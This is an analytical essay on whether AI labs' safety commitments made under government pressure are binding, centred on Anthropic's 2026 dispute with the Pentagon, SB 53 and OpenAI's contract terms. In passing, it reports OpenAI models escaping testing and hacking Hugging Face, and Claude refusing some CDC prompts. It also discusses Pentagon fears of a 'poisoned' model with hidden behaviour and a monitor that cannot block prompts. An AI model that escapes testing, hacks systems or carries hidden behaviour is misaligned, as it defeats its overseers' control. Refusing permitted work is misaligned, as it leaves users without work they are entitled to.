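# Whether safety commitments that AI labs make under government pressure bind, and how they can be undone

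## What labs promise, and what it means for a promise to bind

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), gave the AI company Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models or face a ban from government work. The department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, was already a customer, and Anthropic had agreed to remove most of its restrictions on military use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company refused to remove its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

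AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, have made many safety commitments under government pressure. A commitment is a stated limit or duty that a lab accepts about how it builds and releases its AI, or about what customers may do with it. Officials sometimes want a lab to drop a commitment or accept a new one, and they can threaten it in either case. Whether the result lasts depends first on its legal form, which determines who can change it.

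### Who can change what

A safety policy that a lab publishes on its own is the easiest commitment to make and to rewrite. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic describes it as voluntary and as "a living document". The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. Nobody else has to consent, but Anthropic undertakes to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to log the changes.

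Anthropic's online version history (2026) and the July update together list nine versions in under three years, five of them since 24 February 2026. Many of the edits are small, and some add oversight. The 24 February rewrite was a large change because it dropped Anthropic's promise to keep its models' risk at an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did.

The two limits in the Pentagon dispute were instead usage restrictions, terms in which a lab forbids named uses of its model. They were part of a usage policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted. Under contract law, neither side can ordinarily rewrite such a term alone while the contract lasts. But either side can refuse the next contract, and the dispute began at that stage. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, officials asked for an all-lawful-uses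 term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered equivalent wording to be included in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

A usage restriction is an unusual kind of promise for a lab because the customer makes it. The customer agrees not to use Claude in certain ways, and Anthropic can release the customer from that promise at any time. The limits protect members of the public, who are not parties to the agreement. Anthropic would also have had difficulty detecting a breach. The court described the restrictions as "a purely contractual limit" and found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model.

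A pledge signed with a government may be no harder to leave than one posted on a company's website. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here refers broadly to AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this. The Accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Any of the companies, or the White House, can therefore withdraw on its own. However, the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech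 czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

A statutory duty is the only one of these forms that a lab cannot drop on its own. California's SB 53 (2025) requires each large developer of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also forbids materially false statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's note *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

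Even under SB 53, the legislature requires labs to have a framework but deliberately lets them write much of it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it needs nobody's approval. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an arrangement in which companies devise their own risk practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and officials check their claims.

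Anthropic addresses SB 53's specific requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise just because it appears in that policy. The legal weight of a promise depends on which document contains it.

### Three senses of "bind"

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which is only one sense in which a commitment can bind. A commitment binds legally if someone can have a court enforce it, and morally if the promiser would do wrong by breaking it. In a looser, practical sense, it binds for as long as keeping it is in the promiser's interest. People conflate these senses, but a commitment can bind in one and not in another.

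In the legal sense, a promise binds only if someone has the right to sue over it and its text is definite enough for a judge to apply. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue. Under a usage restriction, the lab or a partner that holds the contract can sue, but either may prefer to keep a large customer happy.

The dispute over Anthropic's February rewrite was about whether its commitments were morally binding, rather than legally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believed the company had broken its commitments, and that some now thought labs' safety promises were worthless. GovAI, on balance, took the other side, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, though it worried that other labs would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. The main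 question is whether a company that openly withdraws a promise has wronged the people who relied on it, or has treated them better than a company that leaves the promise in place and ignores it.

Most people would morally excuse someone who broke a promise made at gunpoint. A lab that signed a commitment to escape a blacklist may claim the same excuse, and its critics may answer that a company with lawyers and other customers does not face that kind of threat.

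A lab that keeps a promise out of self-interest needs no enforcer, but interests change. OpenAI opposed SB 53 when it was a bill. In August 2026, after its own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Other events could turn a company against rules it had supported. Anthropic's policy allows for a change in its own interests. The company undertakes to delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety case if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, but the commitment ends once it believes that it no longer has a significant lead.

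The February dispute shows how the three senses can differ. No court could have made Anthropic keep its two limits, since it was free to waive them. Its immediate commercial interest was in dropping them, because the Pentagon had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million the previous July and its business with other agencies was also at risk. Anthropic still refused, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A sceptic can reply that a reputation for keeping promises has commercial value with staff and other customers, so the refusal may have served the company's long-run interest. An outsider cannot tell from one refusal whether values or long-run interest motivated it.

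### Four ways of coming undone

A court can cancel a commitment only if the commitment has legal force. A judge may release a lab from a contract it signed under economic duress, meaning an improper threat that left it no reasonable alternative, or may strike down a statute that imposes a duty on the lab.

A lab can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with part of its policy in February. Withdrawal at least tends to be visible, and SB 53 requires a developer to explain any material change to its framework.

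The government can override a commitment that the lab still wants to keep. At the February meeting, Hegseth warned that, as an alternative to the ban, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Governments can also remove the law on which a commitment rests. A draft bill from two House members, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would put federal duties on large developers and stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". On its face, that wording could cover SB 53. Presidential orders are even more fragile. When leading AI companies gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments in July 2023, the administration announced that an executive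 order was on the way, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI governance documents. That order, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, is now defunct.

A promise can also lapse. Lapses are the hardest to see because nobody announces them. A contract reaches its end date, an audit runs a quarter late, or a team loses its budget. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy had run out, and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months. The three-day delay was trivial, and the company's reason for the change, that rushed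 tests are worse, is fair. But the company found the lapse, judged it harmless and rewrote the rule with no outside party overseeing the process.

### Pressure towards fewer limits, and towards more

The February ultimatum pushed a lab towards fewer limits. By the end of September the White House was pushing the other way, and Basu wrote that Trump had "extracted" the Accord from the companies after a run of AI safety failures. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the two officials introduced a bill to slow AI development at the start of December. Anthropic alone has faced both kinds of pressure within a year.

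Both sides in the Pentagon dispute had serious arguments. Hegseth held that the law and elected leaders determine how the military fights, and that a vendor that forbids certain uses has a veto over operations. Anthropic answered that it knew where its models fail, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. A reader who finds one argument more persuasive will be tempted to judge the deal that serves it less strictly.

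The legal tools work the same way whether the pressure is for safety limits or against them. If a lab can cancel an all-lawful-uses term because it agreed under threat of losing contracts, it can also cancel a duty to submit to audits that it accepted under the same kind of threat. If an official may blacklist a company for keeping a safety limit, a later official may blacklist one for refusing a limit. The same test therefore has to apply to pressure in both directions. Safety limits arguably deserve stronger protection because they shield people who had no say in the deal, though the Pentagon can make the same argument for national defence. That argument is a reason for a legislature to write a limit into law, but it does not help anyone predict whether a particular deal will hold.

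### Buyer, regulator and sovereign

The meaning of a government threat depends on whether the government is acting as a buyer, a regulator or a sovereign. As a buyer, it can choose its suppliers and ask for the terms it wants. Anthropic's lawsuit did not affect that freedom. The judge, Lin (2026), said in her preliminary order in March that the order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or stop it from moving to other providers, and her final ruling in August also left the Pentagon free to choose its vendor. As a regulator, the government makes general rules for every company of a certain kind, as California did with SB 53. As a sovereign, it can use powers that no customer has, such as prosecuting a company or compelling it to supply a product.

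Officials switch without warning between acting as a customer and acting as the government. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, as any large customer might. He then raised the Defense Production Act, which only the government can invoke. His other threat, a supply-chain-risk designation, is harder to classify. It is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and the power he used, Section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude such a supplier from certain sensitive purchases, much as a cautious buyer might. But Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no authority for that in the statute.

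"The government" also means several public bodies. California regulates labs that the Pentagon buys from, and Congress can overrule California. When the Accord was signed, the White House bought nothing, made no rule and issued no order to the companies, but everyone present knew it could do these things later.

### What to ask of a commitment

The order of the questions below matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. For example, a lab that refused to give in has no deal to cancel, and what happens to it depends on whether the government's threat was lawful.

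1. What did the government threaten, in which capacity, and what would it have cost the lab?
2. What did the lab promise, drop or refuse, in which legal form, and who can change it?
3. Did the law allow the threat?
4. If the lab gave in, could it cancel the deal by pleading economic duress?
5. Who can enforce the commitment, and against whom?
6. Will both sides still want to keep it after an election, a rival's new model or a safety failure has changed what each would get without a deal?
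7. What became of earlier companies that made promises under similar pressure?
8. What wording would make the commitment harder to undo?

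## What the government threatened, and what it would have cost

Anthropic sued the Pentagon on 9 March 2026, and the government then had to file its internal papers on the dispute. Negotiations between a lab and a government are rarely this well documented. The record includes the negotiators' emails, the officials' public posts and sworn statements from both sides, so an outsider can check what the Pentagon demanded, what it said would happen if Anthropic refused, and what it then did.

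A customer is making a threat if it promises to harm a supplier outside the deal, for example by driving away the supplier's other customers. If it only says it will buy elsewhere unless the supplier accepts a term, it is bargaining, because the supplier would lose only that sale. By this test, the Pentagon was bargaining until 24 February 2026 and threatening Anthropic from that day on.

### From valued supplier to ultimatum

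US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company its two-year agreement, and in August the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. Anthropic's two bans applied throughout this period, and no official called them a security risk.

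In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract term allowing all lawful uses of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, did most of the negotiating, exchanging emails and draft contract wording from 4 December to 4 March. The tone was polite, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth's order on contract wording, in a memorandum of 9 January, made the demand firmer, but the most Anthropic stood to lose at this stage was its Pentagon work.

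Both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he gave a newspaper interview on the same subject. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that the models were insecure. He then set the deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk at once and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was in the room. It is only one side's version, but the government did not dispute it, and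 within three days officials had done most of what she said he had threatened.

### The threat carried out

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could safely do, and that the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the requested access.

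President Trump answered on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He added a threat to use the full power of his office against Anthropic, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He called the decision final and said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

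The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk, dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

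On Anthropic's reading of that email, an official who feared that a supplier would sabotage military systems would hardly be a few words away from signing a contract with it. Government lawyers replied that the continued talks showed the Pentagon wanted its contract term and was not punishing the company for its opinions. Either way, Michael was still trying to reach a deal with a company his memo had called an "unacceptable national security threat".

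The government's lawyers later told the district court that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If that was the danger, signing on 27 February would not have removed it, yet Hegseth had presented signing as the way to avoid the designation.

### Two powers to exclude a supplier

The papers Anthropic received on 4 March invoked two statutes. Both let the Pentagon exclude an information technology supplier, but they differ in what an official must find, how the supplier gets a hearing and which court can review the decision.

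Congress passed Section 3252 after members became concerned in 2010 that a global supply chain had exposed military networks to attack. To use it, the Pentagon has to find a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it, to spy on or disrupt it. Such systems include those used for intelligence, those used to command forces and those inside weapons.

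The secretary must first consult procurement officials, then determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. In Anthropic's case Michael wrote the assessment, although he was also negotiating the contract. He explained that reorganisations in 2025 had moved AI assessments to his office. Hegseth's letters to Congress asserted that nothing milder would work but discussed no alternatives.

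A Section 3252 designation only excludes a supplier, as a contractor or subcontractor, from purchases for national security systems. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the court defence contractors could still use Claude for commercial work, for other federal agencies and even, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. The chief information officer's instructions of 5 March were much broader, covering all Pentagon systems and all contracts with defence companies. The Pentagon needs no special power to remove software from its own computers, but a contractor reading those instructions would not have guessed how many uses of Claude the lawyers would later say were still allowed.

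Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the risk may come from "any person" and includes extracting data from a product or otherwise manipulating it. An official therefore does not have to call the supplier an adversary. Anthropic argued that Congress nevertheless aimed the law at deliberate sabotage by hostile actors.

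Under Section 4713, the head of an agency must ordinarily notify a supplier and let it respond before excluding it. The agency head must then determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and specify which kinds of purchase the exclusion covers. After that, the agency can refuse to contract with the supplier and bar its contractors from using the supplier as a subcontractor on the agency's work. If "an urgent national security interest" requires it, the agency head can exclude the supplier first and hear its response later.

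The Pentagon used the exception. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Hegseth signed the determination excluding Anthropic on 3 March. The company received the notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. The Pentagon later considered Anthropic's objections and kept the exclusion in place.

Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under Section 4713, and the supplier has 60 days to petition for review. Anthropic therefore had to challenge two designations, issued on the same day over the same contract dispute, in courts on opposite sides of the country. It won in one court but remained excluded under the other designation.

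### Two bans without a statute

Neither designation power lets the Pentagon decide what other agencies buy. Trump's post covered the whole federal government but cited no law. Agencies still obeyed within hours. The General Services Administration withdrew Claude from its shared AI service, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Energy Department's nuclear security arm issued stop-work orders.

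The agencies had read the president's post, and several announced that they were following it. Government lawyers later called the agencies' decisions "internal IT housekeeping". Any agency may choose its own software, but these agencies had not each compared Claude with its rivals and found it worse.

Hegseth's order to contractors was the widest measure, because it applied even to dealings unconnected with defence. Its literal wording covered Google and Amazon Web Services, which both sell to the Pentagon. According to a disclosure in Anthropic's brief, they are also the only publicly held owners of 10 percent or more of its stock. Losing the ability to deal with them, and with every customer that also sells to the military, would have made it hard for Anthropic to operate.

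The government conceded that no statute authorised this order. One of its lawyers told the judge that the boycott was "no longer in case", according to Lawfare's account of the hearing. But Hegseth had not withdrawn it by the end of August, and earlier in the case government counsel had declined to agree to an injunction against it. The order also had some force without legal authority, because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could enforce the boycott by quietly not renewing a company's contract. Several law firms advised clients within days that defence contractors might do best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

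The cost of a threat depends on how contractors would react to it, as well as on what the statute says. A contractor with a large Pentagon account and a small Claude subscription has little reason to test whether an order is lawful.

### A security risk and an essential supplier

Hegseth's alternative threat on 24 February was to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have meant declaring Anthropic essential to national security. The 1950 Act is best known for letting the government put defence orders ahead of a company's other orders. Hegseth never invoked it, so no court had to decide whether it also lets the government remove the conditions a supplier places on a product.

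The two threats would have affected Anthropic's commitment differently. A designation penalizes a lab for keeping its limits, but the limits survive if the lab can withstand the penalty. A valid order under the Defense Production Act would have removed Anthropic's limits without its agreement. That might have been easy, because the two restrictions were purely contractual.

The district court considered the government's two positions on Anthropic inconsistent. Compelling the company would have meant treating Claude as necessary to the country's defence, whereas designating it required Hegseth to find that the company endangered military systems.

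They can be reconciled, because the more a military depends on a tool, the more damage an unreliable supplier can do. An official might therefore sensibly want either firm control of Claude or no Claude in the system at all. That dependence could also explain the six-month phase-out, since removing a model from working systems overnight is dangerous too.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports from around that time, cited in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were already deploying Mythos. The government gave the court no evidence of why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

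### The Pentagon's reasons

Arguing the Pentagon's case, Hegseth objected to a vendor having a veto over operations. Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone beyond its usage terms and asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

He based that claim on a meeting of 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility on an otherwise absolute ban, but an officer in the middle of an operation would see having to call a company for permission as giving it a veto. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions.

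The second concern was that the Pentagon could not see inside the model. Michael's memo described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic answered with technical evidence that the government did not rebut. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it.

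The government's account then narrowed. On 17 March Michael was still warning in a sworn statement that Anthropic might shut off access during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and by the summer the government said it feared that the company would deliver a "poisoned" new version. Testing cannot rule out every hidden behaviour in a large model, so that fear has some basis, but it applies to every supplier of such models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than the others', so the difference was whether officials trusted the company.

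The D.C. Circuit majority gave the Pentagon's worry more weight, pointing to how Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", written principles that include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, so Claude may refuse a task that no contract forbids. The judges noted that built-in restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The government's briefs in California repeatedly cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix.

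The third reason was that an Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, had questioned Claude's use in an actual military operation when speaking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software. Michael thought the existing contract clearly permitted this use. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. The California judge saw a single question that Anthropic had not acted on, but the majority in Washington saw a dispute about what the restrictions meant, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Commanders need to know this before an operation starts, and a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" leaves room for argument about which systems it covers.

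Michael also cited Anthropic's public conduct, writing that the company had used the negotiations for its own public relations and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This was the riskiest reason in the memo to give for a government sanction, and Anthropic built its free-speech claim around it, although a customer may reasonably lose patience with a supplier that argues its case in the press.

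Most of these are good reasons for a military to buy a different model, but much weaker reasons to stop a defence company from using Claude in its payroll office. The government's lawyers never tried to defend that part of Hegseth's order on its merits.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

Losing the contract would have been a small part of the cost. The contract was worth "up to $200 million" over two years, or about $100 million a year at most.

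Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by "50–100 percent", and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least two billion, Anthropic feared losing at least ten times as much in one year as the whole two-year contract could pay. Almost all of the pressure came from the harm the government could do to Anthropic's business with others.

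These figures are Anthropic's own estimates, which it produced for a lawsuit in which it needed to show serious harm. They describe the worst case, in which every measure took full effect and the company could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors. The government did not rebut them, but no outside party seems to have checked them for the court.

The evidence is firmer for the four weeks between the posts and 26 March, when the California judge suspended the measures before her. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no military role. Trade associations for government contractors reported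 terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. The customers who contacted Anthropic did not necessarily cancel, and the record contains no total for the business it lost in those weeks.

In April, Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while the court considered the case. The judges refused, though they accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. They were weighing a smaller threat than the one behind the "multiple billions" figure, because the contractor boycott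 and the government-wide ban were already on hold in California.

Anthropic did not collapse. By the summer the government was arguing that the company's valuation had risen, that it still spoke freely and that nobody had yet terminated its federal contracts. The district court replied that this was because the injunction had restored the earlier state of affairs. That is a fair reply, but it also means nobody knows whether the worst-case estimate was right. A valuation reflects what investors expect from the entire business, so growth elsewhere can hide a large loss of defence customers. The months after March do show that Anthropic could withstand the Section 4713 exclusion, which stayed in force throughout, as long as a court blocked the other measures.

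The sources also disagree about the contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice, which seems inconsistent with what the government's lawyers argued in court.

### The position in December 2026

On 27 August, the California judge ruled for Anthropic on the Section 3252 designation and the wider bans. The ruling changed little at the Pentagon. Within days, Michael posted on X that Anthropic remained classified as a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The Section 4713 exclusion was still in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

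The Pentagon was meanwhile replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete for classified work. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, according to a BBC report relayed by *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). It had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was built into several systems, including the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-run data platform where Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence. The Pentagon has expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI instead.

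For defence contractors, the Section 4713 exclusion legally covers only their work for the Pentagon. But after the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome advised companies in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If many stop, Anthropic will lose some of the business that Hegseth's boycott threatened, even though the government no longer defends the boycott.

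Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government are less hostile. Four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, its chief executive joined President Trump in signing the Accord.

Anthropic has so far kept both of its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. On 13 October, it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the panel's decision leaves any American company open to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

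## What the labs kept, dropped or signed

By early May 2026, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The eight included OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Yet OpenAI and Google both say they have the red lines over which Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Either Anthropic lost that business over protections its rivals were granted, or the rivals' contracts protect less than Anthropic wanted. The published wording suggests the second, more clearly for Google than for OpenAI.

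### Telling a limit from a restatement of law

A contract can mention surveillance at length without limiting it. One test is to pick something that the law allows today and the clause ought to prevent, and see whether doing it would breach the contract. If it would not, the clause only restates existing law.

US agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system assemble it into a detailed picture of someone's life. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports legal experts' view that this is lawful and amounts in practice to mass surveillance of Americans. A promise not to track Americans with purchased data would stop this, but a promise to obey the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, would not.

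Restating the law in a contract still has some use, because it can make a customer's illegal act a breach and so give the vendor grounds to end the contract. But it doesn't restrict legal uses, which were the ones that worried Anthropic.

A clause that forbids a lawful use can still fail. The government may change a law or policy the clause depends on, or read the wording more narrowly than the vendor does. The vendor may also never find out about a breach, or may have no way to stop one.

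### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic had conceded a good deal before the ultimatum. By January 2026 its usage policy for Pentagon partners was looser than the one for commercial customers. It allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the negotiations, Anthropic then agreed to drop the remaining restrictions except the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was therefore much narrower than the public argument over who controls military operations.

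Both bans covered lawful uses. Anthropic wanted the surveillance ban because it thought existing law had not caught up with AI. The weapons ban also went beyond Pentagon policy, which has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) writes that Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce. Such prohibitions don't depend on outside rules, so they stay the same when Congress or the Pentagon changes those rules.

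Enforcement was the weak point. Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI published extracts from the deal and argued that it had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. OpenAI listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit".

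Most of the original wording restates existing rules. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The ban on letting the system run autonomous weapons by itself applies only where a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control. The clause on intelligence work rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with these authorities", meaning a list of existing laws, an executive order and Pentagon directives. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) likewise found that the published provisions mostly refer to existing legal authorities.

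In response to the deal, some users boycotted ChatGPT, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the wording of the terms but had not formally signed them.

The new wording forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon accepts that this covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. The law lets the Pentagon buy that data, but the contract, on its natural reading, adds a real limit by forbidding the use of OpenAI's models to track Americans with it. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement.

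Tillipman doubts that the addition is as strong as it looks. It begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The word "intentionally" creates another gap. If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and receives a detailed profile of an American, the Pentagon could say it had not intended to monitor that person. OpenAI's published terms do not define "domestic surveillance" in a way that would settle the matter.

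The amendment did not change the weapons clause, so that limit still depends on Pentagon policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", and that later changes will not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues, from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts, that "lawful purposes" instead means whatever is lawful when the customer acts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, OpenAI's national security lead said the company had intended the phrase to mean the law at signing. But one side's intention carries little weight if the contract does not state it and the other side never shared it.

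The published extracts from the contract give OpenAI little support. They cite one document by date, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing systems before deployment. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date, and the Pentagon writes that policy and can rewrite it. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) raises the same problem, that what counts as lawful can change. A clause elsewhere in the contract may fix the rules in their current form, but OpenAI was publishing extracts to reassure its critics, and it would be strange to leave that clause out.

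### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

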